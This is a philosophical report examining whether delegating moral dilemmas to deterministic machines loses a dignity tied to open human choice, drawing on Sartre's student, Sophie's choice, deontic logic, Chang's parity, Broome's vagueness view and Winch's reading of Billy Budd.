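# Moral dilemmas, human choice and machines: whether an open human decision has a dignity that a machine's decision lacks

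## The claim and the terms it depends on

A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person has two or more moral requirements, can meet each of them but not all, and no requirement cancels the others. Most moral conflicts are milder. If someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes upon an injured cyclist, the emergency cancels the promise, and she owes the friend at most an explanation. In a dilemma, the unmet requirement keeps its force and leaves a moral remainder, which is the guilt, regret or duty of repair that stays with the person whichever way she decides.

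Philosophers have long disagreed about whether dilemmas in this strict sense exist and whether any of them lacks a right answer. The dispute now matters in practice because courts, hospitals and armies use programs to make or help make decisions about liberty, treatment and killing, some of which may be dilemmas. In this report, delegation means letting a machine's output settle a case without a person making that decision. Several philosophers and lawyers object to delegation even when the machine is accurate. They argue that a person who must decide a dilemma makes an open choice, that this openness is somehow connected to human dignity, and that a machine running a program cannot supply that openness.

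Pope Francis made a version of this claim publicly in June 2024 to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that he called for proper human control over the choices that artificial intelligence programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it."

### The argument in five steps

Written out, the claim has four premises and a conclusion.

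1. Some moral dilemmas have no right answer.
2. A person who faces such a dilemma and deliberates about it makes an open choice.
3. The openness of that choice matters morally.
4. The output of a deterministic machine is not an open choice.
5. So delegating the dilemma to such a machine loses something of moral weight.

The conclusion does not amount to a ban, because a more important consideration can justify the loss of something that matters morally. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend a version of the argument against autonomous weapons but grant that a large enough reduction in suffering might override it.

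The problem is the word "open", which steps 2, 3 and 4 all use. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in each step, and it could mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "indeterminate"

Suppose Anna's father told her on his deathbed that her brother Paul is another man's son, and made her promise never to reveal it. Years later Paul asks her outright. She has a duty to keep her promise to her father, but she also has a duty to tell Paul the truth.

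Calling this case indeterminate could mean three things. Normative indeterminacy means that there is no fact about whether Anna ought to tell, rather than a fact that nobody knows. Causal indeterminism means that the laws of nature and everything that happened before she answers do not fix which answer she gives. An open outcome means that, until she speaks, she and Paul can reasonably believe that it may go either way.

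Small changes to the story show that each of the three can occur without the others. Suppose first that no fact settles whether Anna should keep the promise or tell the truth, but her character makes it certain that she will tell, and both she and Paul know it. This case has only normative indeterminacy. Suppose instead that Paul needs to know his parentage for a treatment that will save his life. Anna ought to tell him, and they both know that she will. An undetermined event in her brain could still stop her, but the chance is too slight to take into account, so only causal indeterminism is left. Finally, suppose that Paul still needs the treatment and that the past and the laws of nature completely fix Anna's answer, but the two have been estranged for so long that neither can tell what she will do. There is a right answer and hers is already determined, so the outcome is open only in the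 sense that they can't predict it.

So step 1 gives less support to the rest than it seems to. From the absence of a right answer nothing follows about causes. A person whose brain ran like clockwork could face a question with no right answer, and a program can receive one as input. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) contains both halves of this point. It models a "moral machine" as a deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical picture of a computer, and it also observes that no moral quandary has a right answer if moral anti-realism is true, that is, if morality comes out of human cognition and not from facts independent of it. The machine would still produce an answer every time. (Anti-realism of this kind goes further than step 1 needs, since it takes the right answer away from easy moral questions along with the hard ones.)

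*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states the causal reading plainly. In a philosophical disclaimer, it starts from Kant's view that ethics builds on autonomy and states that responsibility arises only where circumstances do not settle in advance what the agent does, which excludes all deterministic behaviour. The paper then sets this idea aside because its results do not depend on it. Kant is hard to cite in support of this reading, because he wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that with enough insight into a man's mind one could calculate his future conduct as surely as an eclipse, and still maintain that the man is free.

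Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument mainly on the outcome being open. They argue that once a weapon picks and attacks its targets with no person involved, neither the people who deploy it nor the people it threatens can reasonably think that things might still turn out differently.

A fourth kind of openness is similar to these three. At the same G7 summit, Francis discussed programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home, using data such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin and credit rating (Vatican News, 2024). He objected that human beings keep developing and are "capable of surprising us by their actions", which a machine cannot take into account. This openness belongs to the prisoner, not to the process of deciding about him. A human judge who predicted the prisoner's future from a printed table would make the same mistake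 as the program. The remark is a good reason to distrust predictions about people, but it does not support step 2.

### What "deterministic" means for a program

A program is deterministic if the same input and the same internal state always give the same output. Such a program computes a function *f*(*x*, *s*) = (*y*, *s′*), where *x* is the input, *s* the state before the run, *y* the output and *s′* the state after it. The moral machine in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* is a simpler case with no separate state. It is a function from finite strings of symbols to finite strings of symbols.

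The internal state is everything the program has stored, including records of earlier cases, settings that training has adjusted, and the starting number from which many programs generate random-looking numbers. A deterministic program can therefore answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, because its state may have changed in between.

Determinism also does not make a program predictable. A deterministic chess program can beat the person who wrote it, who would need many lifetimes to work through the same positions by hand. If "open" means that the people involved can reasonably believe either outcome is possible, then a deterministic program can leave the outcome open for anyone who does not know its input and state, or cannot do the calculation. Step 4 therefore needs a further reason why this uncertainty falls short of the uncertainty a human decider leaves.

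Step 4 is more plausible on the causal reading, but it still needs qualifying. Under the definition, input and state together fix the output, but the input itself need not be fixed by anything. A sensor might feed the program a reading that no earlier event determined, and the output would then be causally undetermined even though the program was deterministic. A defender of step 4 can fairly claim only that the program adds no openness of its own.

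On the normative reading, the step has no support, because how a program computes an answer doesn't affect whether the question has a right one. The five steps begin with a thesis about reasons and end with one about causes, and a defender has to explain how deliberation connects the two.

### Whose dignity, and how anyone can disrespect it

Step 3 is the claim that openness matters morally, but it doesn't specify to whom. It could matter to the dignity of the decider, which is the standing a person has, or maintains, by making and answering for moral decisions. Or it could matter to the dignity of the person the decision affects, whose standing may require a certain kind of decider or a certain kind of treatment.

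If Anna let a program decide whether to tell Paul, he could complain that something so close to him deserved his sister's own judgement. Anna might separately feel that she had let herself down. One complaint can arise without the other. If she had asked a wise aunt to decide for her, Paul would have had a human decider, but Anna would still have given up a decision that was hers to make. If a monk torn between two private vows lets a program choose between them, he wrongs no one else, so any loss of dignity is his own.

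Some writers make both complaints. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI diminishes the people who hand them over and denies recognition respect to the people the decisions are about. Recognition respect is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving due weight to the fact that someone is a person, whatever their merits. The two complaints need different evidence, and a case can support one without affecting the other.

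Many philosophers and constitutions treat dignity as a status that every human being has and nobody can lose. If they are right, it is hard to see how a machine could take it away.

Having a status is different from receiving the treatment that the status calls for. A woman whose neighbour opens her letters still has her right to privacy, which is why the neighbour wrongs her. Dignity works the same way in German constitutional law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* found a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft incompatible with the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as innocent people were on board. The power was unconstitutional because those passengers would still have their dignity, which no statute could take away.

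Susienka distinguishes two ways in which treatment can degrade people without taking away their status of dignity. It can signal that others do not take their dignity seriously, and it can weaken their ability to live in a manner worthy of it. When a decision is delegated to a machine, she thinks the first happens to the person the decision is about and the second to the person who delegates it. The second charge is partly a prediction that people who delegate will lose the habit of taking responsibility, and observation could count against it. The first depends on what delegation expresses, which may change as people get used to it.

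### Three tests

"Dignity" and "open" can each mean several things, so two people may object to the same machine for reasons that have little in common. Three thought experiments help to tell these reasons apart. In each, we change one fact and see whether the objection remains.

Suppose Anna lets a random device decide for her. She connects a Geiger counter to a lamp and will tell Paul the truth only if the lamp lights within a minute. On the usual understanding of radioactive decay, nothing in the past fixes the result, and Paul can reasonably believe that it may go either way. The counter therefore provides both causal indeterminism and an open outcome. Someone who finds it no better than a deterministic program must think it lacks something other than openness in these two senses. That may be moral agency. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making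 Computers* says that only a moral agent can wrong anyone, so accusing a computer of wronging a person is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating the right to life. The same applies to the Geiger counter, so this objection to machine decisions does not depend on whether the outcome is open.

If human choices are themselves determined, causes fix Anna's answer as surely as they fix a program's, and any objection that rests on causal indeterminism loses the contrast between the two. An objection that rests on what people believe is more promising. Shany and Shereshevsky count the perception that nobody's life story is already written as part of a dignified life, and they cite the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who argues that belief in free will is essential whether or not free will exists. However, people who don't know what a machine will decide could also perceive the outcome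 as open.

Other objections do not mention causes. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. Whether people are responsible for choices that are determined is disputed, but compatibilists, who hold that they can be, could accept his whole objection.

If the dilemma has a right answer after all, step 1 is false in that case, and an objection that depends on it should fail. Susienka's objection survives, because she holds that the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly. Her objection is therefore harder to defeat than the five-step argument, and much broader, since it also covers ordinary decisions that have clear answers and involve no dilemma.

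The tests can show that an objection does not depend on a feature, because the objection survives without it, but the feature may still have added weight. A person can have two complaints against a machine and keep the second after giving up the first. An objection that remains in full under all three tests, however, does not defend the argument from openness. It might be a sound objection about conscience, or about what a judge owes a defendant, but it would then have to be justified on those grounds.

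This report uses eight cases to examine the steps of the argument. The student in occupied France is used for step 1, that some dilemmas have no right answer. The naval captain is used for step 2, that the person who deliberates makes an open choice, and the soldier who holds his fire for step 3, that the openness matters. Two cases are used for step 4, that a machine's output is not an open choice: the film robot, and the coin toss beside a language model. Three are used for step 5, that delegation loses something of moral weight: the hijacked airliner beside the self-driving car, the sentencing judge, and the shortage of ventilators.

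## Sartre's student and whether a dilemma can lack a right answer

One of the cases philosophers cite most often in support of step 1 comes from a lecture that Jean-Paul Sartre gave at the Club Maintenant in Paris on 29 October 1945 and published as *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946).

During the German occupation of France, one of Sartre's pupils came to him for advice. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father had quarrelled with his mother and was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him and had only him to live for. He could try to reach England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay with her. He was sure to help her by staying, but if he left, she would despair, and he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

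Sartre argues that none of the usual guides helps. By Christian teaching, the student should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but that doesn't settle whether he owes more love to his mother or to his comrades, or which road is harder. By Kant's ethics, he should never treat people merely as means, but he risks treating the people fighting on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother that way if he goes. The student suggests following his feelings and staying if he loves her enough. Sartre answers that only staying would show how much he loves her, so he can't consult the feeling first. Asking an adviser doesn't help either, because someone who picks a priest from the resistance already knows roughly what the priest will say. Sartre therefore told him only, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

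The lecture contains an early version of almost the whole five-step argument. Sartre contrasts a person with a paper-knife, whose maker knows its purpose before making it. A person, he says, exists first and has no such purpose, because there is no God to supply one. He concludes that there are no values to consult in advance and that there is no determinism. He adds that only his theory is compatible with human dignity, because materialism treats people as sets of predetermined reactions, like tables or stones.

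The conclusion about determinism doesn't follow. If there is no God, nobody designed a stone for a purpose either, yet the stone still falls according to the laws of nature. So the student's case supports at most step 1.

Even that support is limited, because the failure of a few abstract rules to settle a question does not show that nothing settles it. Sartre's more general reason, that no values exist before people choose them, is, like moral anti-realism, broader than step 1 needs. It implies that the student would also be inventing his answer if he decided not to betray his neighbours to the Gestapo for money. A defender of step 1 needs a reason that applies only to the hard case.

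### Sophie's choice

The student's decision is hard partly because he doesn't know what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports the view that this is the only reason it is hard. On that view, if he were certain to make a difference to the war, he ought to go, and if he were certain to make almost none, he ought to stay.

William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* describes a case without this uncertainty. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. Philosophers call the case symmetrical because the same moral rule supports each child's claim with apparently equal force.

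The symmetry rules out the obvious solution of ranking moral rules by importance. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. Most people agree that preventing harm comes before returning property. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, doubted that any fixed ranking would work, since an important promise can outweigh a slight harm. Even a perfect ranking would not help in Sophie's case, because the same rule supports both options.

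Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist reply that Sophie has only one requirement, which is to save one child or the other. This reply is natural in ordinary cases, such as when two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one. Few people think the swimmer does wrong, whichever stranger she saves. But she only fails to rescue someone, whereas Sophie has to name the child who will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of several things, from prohibition dilemmas, in which everything she can do is wrong. The student's case, if it is a dilemma, is an obligation dilemma, and Sophie's is a prohibition dilemma. Some philosophers find the reply less convincing for prohibition dilemmas.

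Sophie's case is therefore the better evidence that strict dilemmas exist, but it is less useful for showing why an open choice might matter to the person who makes it. In Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong observes that dilemmas without this symmetry force people to choose what kind of person to be. The student will become a soldier or a son who stayed at home, whereas which child Sophie names does not determine what kind of person she becomes.

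### The proof that dilemmas make morality inconsistent

Several philosophers think they can prove that strict dilemmas are impossible. In the proof below, *A* stands for staying with the mother, *B* for joining the Free French, *O* for "ought to" and *C* for "can".

1. The student ought to stay: *OA*.
2. He ought to join: *OB*.
3. He cannot do both: not *C*(*A* and *B*).
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both together: if *OA* and *OB*, then *O*(*A* and *B*).
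5. So he ought to do both: *O*(*A* and *B*), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. If he ought to do something, he can do it: if *O*(*A* and *B*), then *C*(*A* and *B*).
7. So he can do both: *C*(*A* and *B*), from lines 5 and 6.

Line 7 contradicts line 3. The first three lines, which describe the dilemma, are consistent. "He ought to stay" conflicts with "it is not the case that he ought to stay", but nobody has asserted that. The contradiction arises only when we add the combining principle (line 4) and the principle that ought implies can (line 6). Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of these two principles.

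Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, rejected the combining principle. Some judgements about what is good for a person clearly don't combine. For example, two medicines may each be good for a patient even though taking both would kill him. Williams thought the same can be true of judgements about what someone ought to do, so the student ought to stay and ought to go, but it is false that he ought to do both.

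The principle is hard to do without, however. In *Moral Dilemmas* (2015), Shyam Nair gives the example of Smith. The law says he must fight in the army or perform public service, so he ought to do one or the other. His religion is pacifist, so he ought not to fight. It seems obvious that he ought to perform public service, but to reach this conclusion we have to combine his two obligations and see what follows from them together.

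Other philosophers, including E. J. Lemmon, kept the combining principle and gave up "ought implies can". Nair shows that this is not enough. If the student ought to do both things and it is impossible to do both, then what he ought to do is a contradiction, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If he also ought to do whatever follows from what he ought to do, then he ought to do everything, including robbing a bank.

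A second proof uses neither line 4 nor line 6. Suppose that if an act is obligatory, so is everything it necessarily brings with it. The student cannot join without failing to stay, so if he ought to join, he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay. Staying is then both obligatory and forbidden, which a basic principle of the logic of obligation rules out. Williams's solution doesn't block this proof. Supporters of dilemmas usually answer it by denying that obligation passes from an act to everything the act brings with it. They can cite a well-known puzzle in which a passer-by ought to bandage a wounded traveller. He can do so only if the traveller is wounded, but nobody thinks that the traveller ought to be wounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still rates the principles of this second proof as harder to give up than "ought implies can" and the combining principle.

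The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus defined a set of moral rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. If a flood makes it impossible for someone to keep both of two promises, the rules she followed are still consistent, because the flood might not have happened. Marcus thus answers the charge that a moral code which produces dilemmas must be incoherent, but her definition doesn't show which line of the proof to reject. It also doesn't help someone who is in a dilemma now. A defence lawyer may be required to keep her client's secrets and also to tell the court when he commits perjury. These rules are consistent, because there is a possible world in which clients never lie, but she still can't obey both if her client lies in court.

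The remaining option is to deny that strict dilemmas exist. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman do so because they think the principles behind the proofs are true by virtue of what "ought" means. Alan Donagan argued that moral rules hold without exception but contain unstated conditions, so they never conflict unless someone has caused the conflict by his own wrongdoing, for instance by making two promises he knew he couldn't both keep. Utilitarians reach the same conclusion directly from their theory. They rank acts by a single quantity, the well-being each can be expected to produce, so two acts at the top of the ranking can only be equal.

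Each side can accuse the other of assuming what it needs to prove, and neither can win the argument if the only reason to reject the combining principle is that it rules out dilemmas. Examples can't settle it, because one of two obligations may prevail even when the person facing them doesn't know which.

The proofs matter less to step 1 than they seem to. They concern whether both requirements can keep their full force, while step 1 concerns whether any fact settles which one the student should fulfil. Someone convinced by the proofs can say that the student ought to stay or join, but that he is not required to do either one in particular. The student would then face no dilemma in the strict sense, but his question to Sartre would still have no right answer. A defender of the five-step argument could replace "dilemma" in step 1 with "hard moral choice" and weaken the argument only slightly.

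### Guilt, regret and what they prove

Williams and Marcus also argued that dilemmas exist by appealing to moral remainder, the guilt that remains after a choice. If the student joins the Free French and feels guilty about his mother, his guilt seems appropriate. If he had stayed, guilt about his comrades would have been equally appropriate. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whichever way he decides.

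Everyone in the debate agrees that the student should feel bad, but they disagree about whether he should feel guilt or regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely but has no reason to think that she did wrong. Regret can therefore be as strong as guilt, so strength of feeling does not distinguish them. On a common view, the difference is that a guilty person believes she has done wrong. Calling the student's feeling appropriate guilt then assumes that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Terrance McConnell made this objection in 1978. Nair points out that it depends on the common view, so someone who can distinguish guilt from regret in another way need not accept it.

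The assumption that guilt requires wrongdoing is also doubtful. McConnell gives the example of a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. The driver had the right of way and could not have seen the boy. He did nothing wrong, but he feels something very like guilt, and most of us would be disturbed if he felt none and said he owed the parents no apology. Even duties of repair can arise without wrongdoing. A coach who rightly picks one player over another should still encourage the player she left out and help her improve.

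So a dilemma can have a right answer and still leave a moral remainder. Even if the student ought to have joined, he can still owe his mother letters, money and an explanation. This removes one support for step 1. It also means the objection that machines cannot feel regret or make amends, like Susienka's objection, does not depend on step 1.

### The small-improvement argument

There may be a right answer to whether the student should stay or leave, even if he doesn't know it. The two options may be exactly equal. It may be vague which is better, in the way that it can be vague whether a man is bald. Or they may be on a par, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

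The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out a tie. *A* still stands for staying and *B* for joining, while *A+* stands for staying with a minor advantage, such as a neighbour's promise to bring the mother firewood every week.

1. Neither *A* nor *B* is better than the other.
2. *A+* is better than *A*.
3. *A+* is not better than *B*.
4. So *A* and *B* are not equally good.

If two options were equally good, anything better than one would have to be better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than both. The firewood makes staying slightly better, but it hardly settles whether the student should go to war. So the options were not equal to begin with.

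The argument may even apply to Sophie. If the guard had added that the boy would get an extra blanket, few people would say she now had to choose the boy. Perhaps the lives of two children are not exactly tied even when the reasons for saving them are the same.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, used an argument of this form to conclude that some options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one, each slightly less creative than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable.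 Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She applies this claim to each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since Mozart is not more, less or equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls parity.

The student's options can be arranged in the same way. If the journey to England gets gradually more dangerous, staying will eventually be plainly better. By Chang's reasoning, staying and leaving were comparable all along.

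*Parity and Comparability* objects to the assumption about small differences in this part of her case. Someone who believes in incomparability has little reason to grant that assumption, because on his view comparability ends somewhere in the series, and it has to end between two neighbours that differ only slightly.

### The reply from ignorance

The small-improvement argument relies on the judgment that neither option is better, but an opponent can ask how anyone knows that. The options are very different and therefore hard to compare, so perhaps one is better and we have failed to notice.

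Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. She can hardly be wrong about what tastes better to her. Chang then gives a case where people lack this authority over the answer. Members of a hiring committee read everything two philosophers have written, collect opinions from around the world, debate the question, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says that they have positive evidence that neither is better, and that anyone who insists they are mistaken must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

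Neither example closely matches the student's case. He lacks the special authority over his duties that he would have over the taste of tea, and he has far less information than the committee. Many of the facts he lacks, such as whether he would ever get through Spain, are ordinary ones that somebody could find out. Step 1 concerns what would remain of his dilemma if he knew all of them. Chang's examples make it plausible that some hard choices would remain hard, but they don't show that the student's is one of them.

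She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose two careers are very different, and one dollar in salary can never change the first from being worse than the second to being better. With enough salary added, the first career is better, and with enough taken away, it is worse. By the assumption, there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries differ by only one dollar, which contradicts the assumption. So at that salary the first career is neither better nor worse than the second, nor equal to it.

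Defenders of the ignorance view can resist only by denying the assumption about the dollar. They have to claim that one career becomes better than the other at an exact salary, and that nobody can say what that salary is.

### The reply from vagueness

Chang's assumption about the dollar resembles the premise of an old paradox. If one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not bald, then a man with a full head of hair is bald, because we could remove his hairs one at a time until none were left. Nearly everyone thinks this reasoning is flawed, and the usual suspicion is that it exploits the vagueness of "bald". Chang argues that her cases are different and that parity is not a name for borderline cases of "better". John Broome disagrees, and his chapter in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz, applies vagueness to the student.

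Broome compares staying with a series of versions of leaving, ordered from worst to best. In the worst versions, the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail, so staying is definitely better. In the best, the journey is easy and the student will probably do a great deal to liberate France, so leaving is definitely better. For the versions in between, neither option is definitely better. Broome explains this by arguing that "better" has no exact boundary there. We could make the word precise in many acceptable ways, which he calls sharpenings. A version in the middle is better than staying under some sharpenings and not under others.

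This gives the vagueness view an answer to the small-improvement argument. On any one sharpening, there is an exact point at which leaving becomes better than staying, and near that point adding the firewood would change which option is better. Because the point differs between sharpenings, the claim that staying with firewood is not better than leaving is true on some and false on others, so it isn't true outright. On every sharpening, one of the three ordinary relations holds, so we don't need a fourth.

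Broome once supported this view with what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to betterness, it says that if *X* is definitely not better than *Y*, while it is not definite that *Y* is not better than *X*, then *Y* is definitely better than *X*. The idea is that *Y* has an advantage over *X*, which should be enough to make it better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers any large country to any country that isn't large for a holiday, and size makes no other difference to him. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome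 accepts that this shows the principle is not universally true. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without it.

Broome's other evidence is that the middle zone seems to have degrees. As the journey gets safer, the case for leaving grows steadily, and on the vagueness view this is because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. If every version in the middle were definitely not better and definitely not worse than staying, the growth would seem to stop at one edge of the zone and resume at the other. Broome rightly calls this evidence inconclusive, since a believer in parity could measure the growth in some other way.

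Vagueness is the simpler explanation, because we already know that "better" is vague, as nearly every evaluative word is, whereas parity is a relation that nobody had listed before. But the choice between them makes little difference to step 1, since on either account no fact makes staying or leaving the one right answer.

### What each diagnosis leaves to decide

If there is a right answer and the student doesn't know it, he should look for it. He can ask how many people get across Spain and whether his mother has relatives who could help, and he can think harder about what he owes her. A program with good records could estimate how many people get across better than Sartre could. Whether it could help him work out what he owes his mother depends on moral judgement, not on openness. If this diagnosis is correct, step 1 is false in his case.

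If staying and leaving are tied, the student has no better option to find. He can pick in any way he likes, or a program can pick for him (lotteries for ties come up later, with the coin toss). It would be strange if much dignity depended on who picked, unless picking matters even when reasons favour neither option.

Vagueness and parity are a problem for a common kind of program, which gives every option a single number and chooses the highest. For any two options, either one number is higher or the two are equal, and Andersson and Herlitz observe that ordinary numbers cannot accurately represent values related in any other way. Such a program can represent a tie, but the firewood would break it, and the program would then send the student to war or keep him at home because of a few logs.

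This is a fault in the design, not in machines as such. A program could store several acceptable weightings of the reasons and, when they favour different options, report that either option is permissible. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule, due to the economist Amartya Sen, that such a program could follow. Under this rule, a choice is rational if no available option is better. Suppose that a pear is better than an orange, and that an apple is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either of them. The rule excludes the orange and allows the apple or the pear, but gives no way to choose between those two. Chang and others doubt that satisfying the rule is always enough to make a choice rational.

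On the vagueness view, the meaning of "better" has no precise boundary, so whoever makes the choice also has to decide where to draw the line. Legislatures do this when they fix the age of adulthood at eighteen. If the student made the choice himself, he would draw the line himself. If he used a program with fixed weights, its designers would already have drawn it for him and for everyone else who used it.

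He would also have to be consistent over time, as one of Broome's examples shows. On Monday the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On Tuesday the safe route has closed, so he can stay or leave by a dangerous one, and he leaves. He never chose a worse option over a better one, but he ends up with a dangerous journey when he could have had a safe one. Broome thinks it is irrational to abandon an intention without reconsidering it, so the student should not drift into leaving on Tuesday. But this requirement doesn't stop him from leaving if he does reconsider. Broome argues that the vagueness view can protect the student better, because it allows betterness to come in degrees. A program could easily avoid the problem by storing its Monday decision and keeping to it.

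Under parity, the student may choose either option, and full information would not rule one out. Sartre compares his position to that of a painter. There is no particular picture the painter ought to paint, but his choices are not arbitrary, and others can judge the result. Chang thinks the student can give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. Sartre held that the student, in choosing for himself, chooses for all humanity. The British philosopher Peter Winch, using the example of the naval captain, argued instead that a verdict can be right for the person who reaches it without being right for anyone else.

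## Captain Vere's verdict and whether the choice belongs to the person who makes it

Winch took his example from Melville's *Billy Budd* (1924), a short novel set aboard a British warship in 1797, soon after mutinies in the fleet. The ship's master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely accuses a young sailor, Billy Budd, of plotting another mutiny. Budd has a stammer and cannot get a word out in reply. He strikes Claggart, and the blow kills him. Captain Vere is sure that Budd intended neither mutiny nor murder, but the penalty for the blow is death, and Vere fears what the crew will do if he seems weak. He puts Budd before a court of three officers and persuades them to convict, and Budd hangs the next morning.

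Vere takes his officers' reluctance seriously. In his speech to the court he states their scruple, that they are about to condemn a man "innocent before God", and says that he feels its full force too. But he answers that naval officers owe their allegiance to the King and not to Nature. So he recognises both requirements, including the one he decides not to meet.

### The principle Winch attacked

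In *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), Winch used Vere's case to argue against the principle that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone else in a relevantly similar situation. Many moral philosophers take this principle for granted. If a passenger thinks he may ride without a ticket but everyone else must pay, for example, he has to point to some difference between himself and them. Sartre accepted a strong version of the principle when he held that the student chooses for all humanity.

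Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and found that he could not have condemned Budd, but he did not conclude that Vere was wrong.

1. Vere weighed Budd's innocence against his duty as captain and concluded that he had to condemn him.
2. Winch weighs the same considerations on the same facts and concludes that he would have to acquit him.
3. Neither man has missed a fact, ignored a consideration or reasoned carelessly.
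4. If moral judgements are universalizable, at least one of the two is mistaken.
5. Apart from the principle itself, nothing gives us a reason to say that either is mistaken.
6. So the principle does not hold for judgements of this kind.

Many moral realists, who think that moral facts do not depend on anyone's opinion of them, would reject line 3. According to *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, a defence of Winch, they would reply that either Vere or Winch has probably misperceived the situation. They must then say what he misperceived, which is hard because each man could recite the other's reasons. But that doesn't prove that both are right. Two radiologists can know all of each other's reasons and still disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and one of them is wrong. Winch has to explain why Vere's case is different, and his answer is that the radiologists are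 judging something separate from themselves, whereas he and Vere are each judging what he himself must do.

A defender of the principle can also try to account for the example. He might say that Vere's character is part of his situation, so his verdict is right for anyone with that character in that position. This saves the principle but makes it useless, because Vere is the only person it is sure to cover. In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Lilian Alweiss takes Winch to be claiming that the principle is useless in this way, and she denies that his examples prove it. On her view, people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to answer a moral problem, so the dilemmas have no force independent of theory.

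Alweiss also denies that Vere's conflict is a moral dilemma. She sees a clash between a moral duty and a political one. Lynette Reid's *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019) is a reply to this reading. If Alweiss is right, Winch's refusal might show only that he would make a poor naval captain, not what a captain ought to do. However, the discipline that Vere wants to protect also protects the lives of everyone on board a ship at war, and it would be odd to call that concern merely political.

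As an essay in The Montreal Review points out, Winch exempts only a certain class of first-person moral judgements from the principle. He can still hold that some acts, such as hanging a man for sport, are wrong for everyone.

Even if Winch is right, his argument supports the five-step argument less than it seems to. According to Step 1, some dilemmas have no right answer, but Winch thinks Vere's dilemma has one right answer for Vere and another for Winch himself. According to Step 2, the person who deliberates makes an open choice, but someone who finds that he cannot condemn Budd has found that one of his two options is closed. Friends who knew him well might have predicted his verdict. It is his own, and nobody else could have reached it for him, but it isn't open in any of the three senses.

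### What "I could not do it" reports

People say "I could not do it" about many things that have no moral interest, such as picking up a spider when they are afraid of spiders. If Winch's inability to condemn Budd is like that, it is a fact about his psychology and doesn't show that he ought to acquit, just as a fear of spiders doesn't show that spiders are dangerous.

Two questions help to separate the cases: would the inability change if the reasons changed, and would the person want to be rid of it? If Winch learned that Budd had planned the killing for weeks, he could presumably condemn him, while the frightened man still couldn't touch a spider after learning that it was harmless. The frightened man might also gladly take a pill that cured him. Winch would refuse a pill that made it easy to hang an innocent man, for the same reason that he reached his verdict.

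Winch's inability looks moral by both tests. But the first test also gives his critics an argument. If his inability depends on Budd's innocence, then that innocence is a reason, and a reason for Winch should be a reason for Vere. Winch can accept this, since Vere says that he feels its force. The two men differ only over which reason prevails. So Winch's example can show at most that the same considerations count for everyone, while the final verdict may differ from person to person.

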